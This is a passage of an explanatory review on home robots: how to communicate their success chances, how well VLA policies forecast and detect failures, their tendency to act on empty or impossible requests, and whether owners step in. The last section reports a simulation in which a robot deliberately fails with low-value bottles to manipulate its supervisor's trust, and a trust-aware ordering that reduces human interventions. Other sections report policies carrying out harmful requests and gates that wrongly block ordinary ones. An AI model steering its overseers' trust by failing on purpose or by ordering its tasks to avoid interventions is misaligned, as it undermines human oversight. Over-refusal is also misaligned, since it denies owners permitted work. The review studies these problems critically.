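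To measure this benefit, researchers would have to see whether people who had read the warning stood in a better place, moved the pot themselves or told the robot to leave it. The online participants couldn't do any of these things. They did rate whether they would spend time improving the robot before letting it attempt each task, which comes close to asking whether they would teach it. After the video, they also rated whether they would let it do the task again. The paper doesn't report the answers to either question, and it leaves to future work how people decide whether to teach a robot. Its results therefore measure only stated willingness and don't show whether people would actually supervise, teach or decline.

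### Stated trust and actual choices

Information can change what people do without changing how much they say they trust a robot. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abandon the mission. Their choices affected their pay, because they lost five bonus points if the robot fell into a crater, three if they gave up and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand.

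In some missions, the robot first ran 100 simulations of the route and reported its confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than without them. People steered more when the robot reported low confidence, and abandoned more missions when they had a report. Their ratings of the robot's reliability and capability rose only slightly, and not statistically significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

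People also tended to follow inaccurate reports. Some participants had a robot that gave random confidence statements, and they still handed over control when it reported high confidence. If a home robot's estimates are poor, its owner could likewise rely on them and leave the room at the wrong moment.

A second experiment also found a gap between trust and choices, though the choices were hypothetical. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people a computer's rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasts, so that it rained on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, did not by itself bring people's choices closer to the forecasts, but adding a correction for how people perceive probabilities did. Stated trust was about the same with every version, and a similar experiment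 on loan approvals had the same result.

The correction relies on prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. One standard formula for the weight w that a person gives to a stated probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, a value fitted to people in the United States, the formula predicts that people treat an 80% chance as if it were about 68%, and a 95% chance as if it were about 86%. If the formula applied to home robots, an owner who needed a 75% chance of success before leaving a robot alone with a vase would turn down a robot that succeeded 80% of the time. The robot would have to display about 91% for the owner to treat its chance of success as 80%.

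That display would give a false forecast, and an owner who counted the breakages would eventually notice. It would also mislead anyone who took the percentage literally, for example when working out a break-even point. A manufacturer could avoid this by stating the true rate and adding a recommendation, such as to stay nearby.

### Words, fractions and percentages

Medical researchers have studied for decades how to tell people about probabilities. In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) draw on 316 papers. They find strong evidence for using the same denominator throughout and for pictures that show a part of a whole, such as ten small vases with two broken. They also find strong evidence against verbal terms and "1 in X" formats, which can make a probability seem larger.

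Sheidlower and colleagues followed some of this advice by giving a percentage beside each fraction. The fractions had denominators of 5, 10 and 12, which makes them harder to compare. Expressing every result out of 100 would fix this, but "80 out of 100" suggests far more testing than "4 out of 5". A display could instead give the rate as 80% and add that it comes from five attempts. According to Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, how best to communicate this kind of uncertainty is still an open question in medicine too.

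In ten randomised trials that Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) reviewed in *Words or numbers?*, people thought side effects were more probable when a leaflet described the risk in words than when it gave a number. A talking robot that warned it would "occasionally" drop things, instead of giving a number, might therefore discourage its owner from giving it tasks it could do well.

People also disagree about what such words mean, and their answers can depend on how researchers ask. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports what people in Scotland thought "likely" meant in an avalanche warning. Among the public, 54% put it at 50% or less when they answered with a frequency, but only 18% did when they gave a percentage chance. If a robot says it will "likely" manage the vase, one member of a household could think success is almost certain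 while another thinks the odds are about even.

Better wording may improve understanding more than it improves decisions. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues report much stronger evidence that number formats change perceptions than that they change health behaviour or intentions. Home robots may differ, because an owner can act on a number in seconds by walking over to the robot, while a patient may have to change a habit for years. No study cited here has tested this with a home robot.

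Hedging can also make people more cautious about everything. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI's hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A robot that expressed doubt about every chore would have a similar problem. To help its owner decide, it would need to express less doubt about the towels than about the vase.

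### Explanations after a failure

After a failure, the owner has to decide whether to let the robot try again and whether to change something first. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied which explanations help with these decisions. Their simulated robot had to carry objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter and failed for one of six reasons. The 70 participants, none of whom had diagnosed every failure correctly without help, had to name the cause and choose a remedy.

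Explanations helped more when they included the cause. People were significantly better at identifying the cause when they were told that the object was hidden from view, and not only that the robot "could not find the object." Mentioning the last step the robot had completed also seemed to help. The best explanations included both the cause and the last completed step, and they were especially useful for faults inside the robot that people could not see from the scene.

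The failure cases for the 16 robot tasks are closer to the less helpful kind, because Sheidlower and colleagues deliberately described what the arm did without saying why. A description such as "may drop the can" is enough for an owner who only wants to know where to stand, but fixing the problem requires knowing whether the can was too slippery or too far away.

That information may be hard to get from a VLA policy. The robot in the kitchen simulation had separate steps for detecting an object, planning a grasp and moving the arm, and each could report an error. A policy that turns images directly into movements doesn't have these separate steps. Das and colleagues trained a model to write explanations automatically, and it produced the correct one about 82% of the time in an office it wasn't trained on. In a second experiment, with 41 people, these explanations worked about as well as handwritten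 ones. But the model was trained on the same six causes, so it couldn't have correctly explained a failure with a seventh.

Owners also vary in what they already know. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) presents a test that gives expert and novice listeners the same request for help from a robot. Designers can use its 446 human-written requests and 1,302 listener trials to check whether a message that makes sense to an engineer is also clear to a new owner.

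### When an apology raises trust

Some explanations mainly improve people's opinion of the robot. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed on purpose in three of the six rounds. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or closed its gripper too loosely to pick the piece up. Afterwards it either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said something might have gone wrong, or apologised and named the fault. When it named the fault, it also corrected a misplaced piece or a failed grasp.

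Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a 7-point scale after the first failure. When the robot misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the problem. Acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference, perhaps because the robot had already recovered by itself.

The vague apology raised trust about as much as the precise one, with no significant difference between them. But it gave almost no information about what had happened, and the person still had to find and fix the problem. Some extra trust is reasonable, since a robot that notices its mistakes is safer than one that doesn't. However, the apology didn't make the next grasp more likely to succeed, so an owner who left the robot alone because of it would be misled.

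An explanation can also make a robot's action seem more deliberate. In an online study in *REX* (2024), robots that tried to repair a problem and explained why earned more trust and satisfaction than a robot that did nothing. One participant came to see the repair as "an intentional, thought-through action". This helps when the robot's reasoning is sound, but a robot that had misjudged the situation could explain itself just as fluently.

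Experiments with AI advice on a screen show the same risk more directly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who had seen an AI's answer were right 49.8% of the time. Adding the AI's explanation left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81.

### Learning how far to believe the robot

Owners could get better at reading a robot's estimates through experience. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly.

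One group had an overconfident AI, which typically reported about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. These people judged it correctly 55% of the time at first and 87% of the time by the last ten trials. People with an underconfident AI improved about as much. The hardest AI to judge was more often right when it reported low confidence, and 44% of the people who had it failed to learn the pattern.

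Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence c into the accuracy v that a person expects:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. (This w is not the w in the prospect theory formula.) On average, people started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they expected an AI with a stated confidence of 80% to be right about 83% of the time. After each answer, they adjusted both values in proportion to how wrong they had been.

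This starting belief is compatible with the prospect theory formula, in which 80% carries the weight of only 68%. The formula describes how heavily people weigh a probability when they decide, so a person may believe that a robot has an 83% chance of success and still give that chance less weight when a broken vase is at stake.

Owners would learn more slowly at home than participants did in the dot experiment. An ideal judge in that experiment could have been right 97% of the time, whereas the best rule for the 16 robot tasks is right only 76% of the time, so an owner would learn less about the estimates from each success or failure. The participants also completed 50 trials in a few minutes, without the risk of breaking anything. If the robot were overconfident about glass but underconfident about towels, an owner would have to learn a separate correction for each.

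Manufacturers could build some of this practice into the first days of ownership. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes "capability onboarding", structured sessions in which owners experience the robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. It also calls for standard signals of what a robot can and cannot do, so that people don't have to learn new ones for each machine. The sessions would need to include failures as well as successes, because an owner who had only seen the robot succeed couldn't tell whether an estimate of 80% was accurate or too low.

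## Can the robot tell that a task is beyond it, and will it hold back?

In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, the robot's "estimates" were actual test results. For an unfamiliar task, a robot would have to base its forecast on the request and its camera images. If the forecast was wrong, the robot might still notice during the attempt that something was going badly. Either way, recognizing the problem would protect the vase only if the robot then stopped, refused or asked for help.

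### Forecasting success before the first movement

A robot's forecasts are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. For example, it should succeed in about 80% of the attempts for which it forecasts an 80% chance of success. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested simple forecasts based on the policy's own probabilities. The policy OpenVLA divides each movement into seven parts, such as a shift to the left or a turn of the wrist, and gives a probability to every possible value of each part. Before the robot moved, Zollo and Zemel took the highest probability for each part, averaged the seven, and treated the result as the robot's chance of completing the task.

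That number measures how sure the policy is of its next movement, not how likely it is to complete the task. It also changes with the wording of the instruction. Zollo and Zemel averaged it over 20 rephrasings of each instruction, while the robot still acted on the original, and this cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. They tested only in simulation, with policies already adapted to the tasks.

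Many newer policies, including π0.5, generate continuous movements and don't produce these probabilities. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, instead estimate how familiar a situation is from the numbers the policy computes internally. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the policy's internal numbers for each moment of its successful demonstrations, and combine them with the position of the arm and gripper.
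2. Give each moment its own random string of 64 coin flips, written as +1 or −1, and train a small network to predict the flips.
3. Run the network on the new situation and add up the squares of its outputs. A large total means the situation is unfamiliar.
4. Convert this total into a chance of success, using a small set of attempts that people have labelled as successes or failures.

The coin flips are a way of counting similar moments in the demonstrations. If a moment occurs once, the network can memorise its flips exactly, and the average squared output is 1. If four nearly identical moments each have their own flips, the network's best prediction is the average of those flips, and the expected square falls to 1/4. For n similar moments it is 1/n. The network also takes into account how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a problem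 after a lift.

The last step uses this formula, where u is the unfamiliarity score:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(a × u − b))

The labelled attempts determine a and b. Before the robot moves, u depends only on the first image. Later, u can combine the scores from every moment so far.

### Does the forecast add anything to an average?

Calibration alone is a weak test. A robot that succeeds at 91% of its tasks and always predicts a 91% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help its owner tell which attempts will fail. Huang and colleagues included such a forecaster in their comparison. On π0.5, it had the lowest calibration error of any method but could not tell failures from successes at all.

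The Brier score is a better test because it also rewards forecasts that separate successes from failures. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the robot succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower scores are better. Always forecasting the true average success rate p gives a score of p(1 − p).

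The table compares that score with Huang and colleagues' results for π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, the simulated test in which Zhou and colleagues changed familiar tasks.

| What changed | Success rate | Score from quoting that rate | Forecast before starting | Estimate midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 86.3% | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.038 |
| The object's position | 82.5% | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.024 |
| The wording | 96.6% | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
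| The task itself | 3.5% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.004 |

Before the robot moved, its forecasts were no better than using the average for that kind of change, and they gave almost no indication of which attempts would fail. Results under the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus were similar.

The forecasts also reflected those averages only because Huang and colleagues had recalibrated the forecaster on labelled attempts at the changed tasks. π0.5 almost always failed the tasks in the last row, and the recalibrated forecaster gave it a suitably low chance of success. But an owner asking for a new chore has no labelled attempts to supply, and the study doesn't report how accurate the forecasts would have been without them. A robot calibrated on its familiar chores might have forecast a 90% chance of success on the tasks in the last row.

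The midway estimates look far more useful, though the test probably overstates their usefulness. For successful attempts, Huang and colleagues calculated the halfway point from the time the robot succeeded, which no robot could know midway through an attempt.

On a physical arm, the method's forecasts were slightly less accurate than predicting each task's average success rate every time, though those averages were known only after the attempts. Over 151 attempts, the method's Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.053 for putting a cup on a table, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Predicting the averages would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. The robot folded the towel in exactly half its attempts, so a forecast of 50% every time would have been more accurate for that task than the method was.

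Another approach is to predict what the attempt would look like. A world model is a program that generates video of what would follow from a robot's movements. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used one to predict the success rates of six policies over the same 90 sessions. GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether each attempt had worked. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. That is impressive, but the correlation is based on six averages, one per policy, and the world model was given the movements each policy produced in the session. The result doesn't show that the model can predict whether the next attempt will fail.

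World models may also be less informative about new objects. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found that predicted success rates closely followed real ones when the background changed or distracting objects appeared. With new target objects, all the policies had low success rates, which made it harder to tell them apart. The simulator also revealed some potentially unsafe behaviours that the researchers reproduced on real robots. A manufacturer could use the simulator to find likely failures before selling the robot, even if it can't predict whether a given attempt in someone's kitchen will succeed.

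### Detecting a failure under way

Once the arm is moving, the robot has more evidence about whether it can do the task. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's confidence became more reliable up to about the middle of a task and then stopped improving or got worse. Late in a failed attempt, the policy could assign very high confidence to its next movement even though it could no longer complete the task.

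In one simulated attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, the robot's confidence dropped sharply before its arm reached the bottle, and the arm later knocked the bottle over. A rule that stopped the robot when confidence was low and the gripper was near an object might have prevented this. The same rule would have stopped another attempt that succeeded despite a dip in confidence during the grasp.

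*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector trained specifically to recognise failure. It relies on a pattern in the policy's internal numbers, which tend to move into the same region when an attempt is going wrong, even if the tasks are different. The detector works as follows:

1. Record many successful and failed attempts at several tasks, and label each attempt only by how it ended.
2. Train a small network to turn the policy's internal numbers at each moment into a warning score, high for failed attempts and low for successful ones.
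3. Add up the scores as a new attempt proceeds.
4. Raise an alarm if the total goes above a threshold, which changes over the course of the attempt.

The alarm can stop the robot or call a person. The extra computation takes less than a thousandth of a second per step, so it doesn't slow the arm.

To test the detector on new tasks, the researchers left some tasks out of its training. They measured how often it scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Averaged over four simulated tests, this version of the detector was right 81% of the time on tasks it had trained on and 78% on new ones. The best competing method was right 74% of the time on new tasks, and methods based on the policy's own probabilities were right 55% to 62% of the time. The detector therefore carries over to new tasks, though it would still rank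 about one pair in five wrongly.

These tasks were new to the detector, but in three of the four simulated tests, the robot's policies had already trained on the full set of tasks. The 78% is therefore weaker evidence about a chore that nobody has taught the robot.

Some detectors learn only from successes and treat anything unusual as a warning. This is attractive in a home because nobody has to cause failures to collect examples of them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents one such detector, FAIL-Detect, whose best settings had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successes that it does not flag.

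FAIL-Detect tested policies that were each trained for a single task. *SAFE* adapted FAIL-Detect's two best methods to robots with many tasks. The methods ranked pairs correctly 75% and 80% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 66% and 71% on new ones. An unfamiliar task looks unusual even when it is going well, so a detector that flags unusual behavior as failure is badly suited to it.

An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent damage. In one of the physical robot's failures, *SAFE* raised the alarm after the arm had frozen, and in another, after an object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm after a freeze is soon enough for almost any chore, but an alarm after a slip is too late to save a vase, which would hit the floor about half a second later. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) report in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* that OpenVLA's internal activity can be used to predict failure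 before it becomes unavoidable. They also used a vision-language model to describe the behaviour associated with particular patterns in that activity. If this worked on a home robot, an owner could get a warning such as "the grip is too high" in time to act on it.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that comes with a guarantee. In a simplified version, a manufacturer first plots a curve of the average warning score over the course of a successful attempt. It then records 19 more successful attempts and notes the furthest each attempt's score rose above the curve. It sorts these 19 numbers from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the curve plus the 18th number.

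Now the robot makes a new attempt that will succeed. If this attempt is similar in kind to the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places would set off an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds however the scores are distributed and however well the network performs.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The 10% limit is also a share of successful attempts, not of alarms, so the proportion of alarms that are real depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the detector catches 70% of failures and the robot is folding towels, at which it succeeds 95% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the detector catches 35 of the 50 failures and gives 95 false alarms, so only 27% of its alarms are real. For a chore at which the robot succeeds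 half the time, 88% would be real. An owner could reasonably learn to ignore the alarm during the laundry and then miss a real one.

The ranking argument also depends on the new attempt being like the earlier ones, and distribution shift makes that less likely. In an unfamiliar kitchen, warning scores might run high even when nothing is wrong, so the robot would keep stopping unnecessarily. The scores might also stay low while the robot failed.

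*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a physical arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. It scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, averaged over nine alarm settings. With the π0 policy, *SAFE* scored 0.41. A detector that raised the alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because the robot failed more than half the time. With a related policy, π0-FAST, *SAFE* scored 0.75 and the constant alarm would have scored 0.77.

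Rajaprakash and colleagues then ran the policies with added objects and reworded instructions, and used these attempts to train the detector and set its threshold. This raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81, so the detector beat the constant alarm with one policy but not the other. This approach also requires the manufacturer to guess what will change.

### Asking for help

Conformal prediction can also help a robot decide when to ask a question. Ren and colleagues introduced an early example, KnowNo, in 2023 for robots that use a language model to plan their next step. The language model lists several possible steps and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every step with a probability above a threshold. Its designers set this threshold using example situations, so that the robot keeps the right step in, say, 90% of cases. If only one step is left, the robot takes it, but if there are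 several, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose an owner asks a robot using KnowNo to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot would probably keep both as options and ask which one the owner meant. But KnowNo deals with uncertainty about what the person wants, and a robot can be certain of that and still lack the skill to do it. If "put the vase on the top shelf" were the only option left, the robot would go ahead without asking, however likely the gripper was to drop the vase.

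To ask for help with difficult movements, a robot would need something like a failure detector to trigger the request. Huang and colleagues simulated such requests with π0.5 on ten kitchen tasks, letting the robot briefly hand control to a more capable policy. Without help, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts. Help in a random 9% of attempts raised this only to 89.7%, while help in the 10% that looked riskiest raised it to 94.7%.

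Targeting help at the riskiest attempts worked better than giving it more often. The robot's success rate was 92.0% when it received help in 30% of attempts and 92.3% when it always received help. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but nothing suggests that asking more often would have improved on 94.7%. However, Huang and colleagues picked out the riskiest attempts after recording all of them from start to finish, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to decide during the attempt.

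### Robots that start without a request

All these methods add to the policy. Jang and colleagues studied what policies do without them, starting with the simplest case for holding back, in which nobody has asked for anything. They used six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. Each checkpoint was tested on the same 200 arrangements of objects, and only the instruction changed. The robot counted as holding still if its arm stayed within 5 cm of where it began, touched nothing and completed nothing.

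When given an empty instruction, none of the six checkpoints stayed still in any of its 200 episodes. Five of them often completed one of the kitchen's tasks, as the table shows.

| Checkpoint | Success at requested task | Completed a task after an empty instruction | After "do something" | After "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (the researchers' version) | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
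| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (official version) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

SmolVLA still acted, despite its low figures. After an empty instruction, its gripper moved to the stove, which was the first thing it touched in 198 of 200 episodes. π0.5 usually put the bowl on the plate, and the researchers' version of GR00T most often put the wine bottle on the rack or turned on the stove.

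Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot isn't moving. So the policy has no examples of doing nothing. This is a different problem from shortcut learning, because the instruction did affect which task the robot did, even though it didn't determine whether the robot acted. When the instruction named another of the ten tasks, the two GR00T checkpoints completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes.

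The result matters most for requests that are clear but impossible to carry out. Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T checkpoints impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither held still in any of 400 episodes, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of them. The researchers' version did much the same when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. If an owner asked such a robot to put away a vase that was still in the dishwasher, it might turn on the stove instead.

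### Three ways to make a policy wait

Jang and colleagues first tried to make the policies wait by putting the words "if no task is given do not move" before each instruction. No checkpoint held still, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. The added words also cut SmolVLA's success rate on requested tasks from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies had apparently treated the words as part of the task description.

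The next remedy was a gate between the policy and the arm. It compares the movements the policy plans for the given instruction with those it plans for an empty one. If they differ by no more than the policy's usual random variation, the instruction has had no real effect, and the gate keeps the arm still. The gate worked well for five checkpoints. It kept the arm still in at least 96% of episodes when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", and wrongly blocked at most 5% of proper requests.

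With π0.5, the gate wrongly let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of proper requests, which lowered the success rate from 96% to 73.5%. This happened partly because one of the blocked tasks was the one π0.5 tends to do anyway, so asking for it barely changed the plan.

The third remedy was more training. Jang and colleagues replaced 15% of the instructions in a GR00T checkpoint's training data with empty, vague or random text, and paired these with staying still. They trained three checkpoints this way, each with a different random seed. In 1,800 episodes where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", none of them completed a task and they almost never touched anything, but the arm often drifted. Depending on the instruction, one checkpoint held still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, another in 25% to 81% and the third in 1% to 57%.

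The extra training did not help with requests that named a missing object. All three checkpoints moved the robot every time, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. They had learned to recognize input that wasn't a request, but not to check whether a real request could be carried out.

A manufacturer could also block all movement until a command arrives. That would stop the robot from acting on an empty command, but not on "do something" or on a sentence the microphone picked up from the television. The tests were run in simulation, in one kitchen layout, with no hazardous tasks, so they don't show how often a robot would cause harm. On this evidence, the policy can't be relied on to refuse, so a product needs other software to screen requests before they reach it. Some products may already have such software.

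### Impossible and hazardous requests

The planner that turns a request into steps is a natural place for that screening, but planners can accept instructions they shouldn't. Jang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues, *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, in which planners accepted ambiguous instructions and instructions with false premises. A cautionary prompt made them decline more often. Similar prompts seem to have less effect on VLA policies. In *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), Hou and colleagues prompted policies to check whether an instruction's premise was true, but this didn't consistently change the policies' behaviour.

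Results for hazardous requests are similar. Jang and colleagues report that Karne and Balaji (2026) found π0.5 completed harmful requests no matter how explicitly the request stated the harmful reason. A policy like that would not refuse to run the care-home resident's "nice and toasty" bath.

A refusal rate for dangerous requests means little without the rate for safe ones, since a robot that refused everything would never do anything dangerous. No study cited here measures how often a robot taught to refuse hazardous chores also refuses ordinary ones. The gate experiment gives the nearest figures. If a household made 20 good requests a day, a gate that wrongly blocked 5% of them would block one a day, and a gate that wrongly blocked 22% would block four or five.

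Suppose the owner is out, and the robot doesn't know whether a vase is an easy one, which it can shelve 95% of the time, or a difficult one, which it can shelve only 20% of the time. In the vase calculation, refusing the easy vase gives up 2.40, while attempting the difficult one loses 6.60. The robot should therefore refuse if the chance that the vase is difficult exceeds about 27% (2.40 divided by 9.00). It should be much more willing to attempt a plastic bowl.

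### How people react when a robot refuses or improvises

The online part of *REX* asked 162 people about a robot that couldn't do what someone had requested. Each person read one of six stories in four versions. In one version, the robot did nothing and gave no reason. In the other three, it did something else and gave an explanation, which ranged from a vague mention of a conflict to a full account of the problem and why it chose that action.

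Only 25% of participants' responses called the robot's behaviour appropriate when it did nothing, and one participant said this made the user feel disregarded. When the robot substituted another action, 48% of responses called this appropriate if the explanation was vague and 77% if it was complete, although the action was the same.

In *REX*, the robot that did nothing was also silent, so the study can't show whether people disliked the refusal or the silence. It therefore doesn't establish that people want robots to improvise instead of refusing. A robot that said "I can't reach that shelf without risking the vase" might have done much better, but neither part of the study tested one.

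The reaction also depended on what the robot did instead. When someone asked for "a drink" and the robot chose one from past habits, only 18% of participants objected. A robot that always asked which drink to bring might annoy more people than one that sometimes guessed wrong. But in another story, a robot that couldn't walk the dogs let them out the back door to play, and 65% called this inappropriate. About half objected when a robot that couldn't reach the garden filled the dining-room vase with flowers from the living room, since somebody would have to replace them.

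The researchers followed this up in person with 24 people, eight for each of three kinds of risk. Participants read stories about a robot's actions and then questioned a physical robot about them. In the safety group, five of the eight thought the robot shouldn't attempt a substitute. One said, "I just want the robot to stop before something bad happens." They wanted it to tell them about the danger and wait for instructions. Where the risk was only extra work, people were happy for the robot to try if the consequences were small. They accepted toys sorted into the wrong places, but not groceries spilled because the robot tried to open a door it couldn't manage.

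A small group gave these opinions about imagined events, and people may be less patient with a real robot that stops to consult them during dinner. Still, the opinions match the arithmetic fairly well, because participants wanted more caution as the possible loss grew.

Several people in the privacy group were willing to let the robot act on its own within limits they had set, such as which rooms it could enter. But the model that plans the robot's actions may not keep to those limits. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on more than 8,000 generated household scenes, asking them to choose what a robot should do next. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When a prompt told them to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preference, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time.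 An owner who tells a robot to put privacy first should therefore check that it does, for example when someone leaves a bedroom door open.

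## Do people watch the robot and step in when they should?

If the robot can't be relied on to hold back, its owner is the last safeguard. In the vase calculation, supervising was the best choice over a wide range of success rates, but only if the owner stepped in when the robot was about to fail. Chen and colleagues tested whether people step in at that point, in the same table-clearing experiments that supplied the vase's point values.

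### Stopping a robot that would have succeeded

A robot arm had to clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it moved towards an object, the person could let it continue or intervene and pick up the object themselves. Points depended on the object and the outcome.

| Object | Robot clears it | Robot drops it | Person intervenes | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
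| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

To study how people make this choice, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people online and obtained 222 usable records. Participants watched a video of the arm reaching for an object, decided whether to intervene, watched the outcome and rated their trust on a 7-point scale. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and usually failed in the other. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, with larger drops when it had been high. After an intervention, trust stayed about the same or dropped slightly. People who always intervene don't find out whether the robot could have done the task.

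The researchers used these records to build a model of the person. Trust and the type of object together determine b, the chance of success that the person expects. The probability that they let the robot continue is then:

1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × (points for a success) − (1 − b) × (points lost in a failure)

According to this formula, someone who expects a 50% chance of success with every object lets the robot continue 62% of the time with a bottle, 27% with the can and 5% with the glass. A version with fewer adjustable values, which ignored trust, fitted the choices almost as well (log-likelihood of −156.40 against −153.37, where higher is better). The records are therefore only modest evidence that trust affected people's choices, although the object clearly did.

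Chen and colleagues then tested two strategies on new participants, using a robot that always succeeded. One strategy ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass, followed by the can and the bottles. The other, trust-aware strategy used the model to plan ahead, starting with the bottles, where people were least likely to intervene, and leaving the glass until last. Online, 101 people saw the trust-aware strategy and 100 saw the other. In the laboratory, ten people tried each strategy beside a real robot arm.

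| Drop in interventions with the trust-aware strategy | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 201 people | 54% | 31% |
| Beside the robot, 20 people | 100% | 71% |

These drops are relative. Each laboratory group had ten people, so a 71% drop must mean that seven people stopped the robot from taking the glass when it went for the glass first, and two did when it left the glass until last. A gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time even if the order made no difference, so the laboratory result for the glass is only suggestive. Total scores, which also reflect the can and the bottles, were significantly better with the trust-aware strategy in both settings. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly.

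Chen and colleagues describe the people who stopped this capable robot as having poorly calibrated trust. But when the robot began with the glass, these people had not yet seen it pick up anything. Someone who thought it had a 60% chance of success was right to take the glass, given what they knew.

### A robot that fails on purpose

Starting with the bottles would also build trust in a robot that was bad with glasses. Chen and colleagues simulated this case, using their model in place of the person and a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try the glass would lose 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8), so the person should intervene. When the robot could choose only the order of the objects, its best plan was to reach for the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was likely to intervene.

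The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose, and cut the value of clearing a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best plan now began with the can, to test the person's trust. If the person took the can, trust was already low and the robot didn't need to fail on purpose. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would trust it less and take the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan designed to maximise trust.

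The plan depends on bottles being worth very little. Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points, so the plan is worthwhile if it makes the person at least about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the original value of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points. Chen and colleagues did not test the plan on people, whose trust might not fall as the model predicts.

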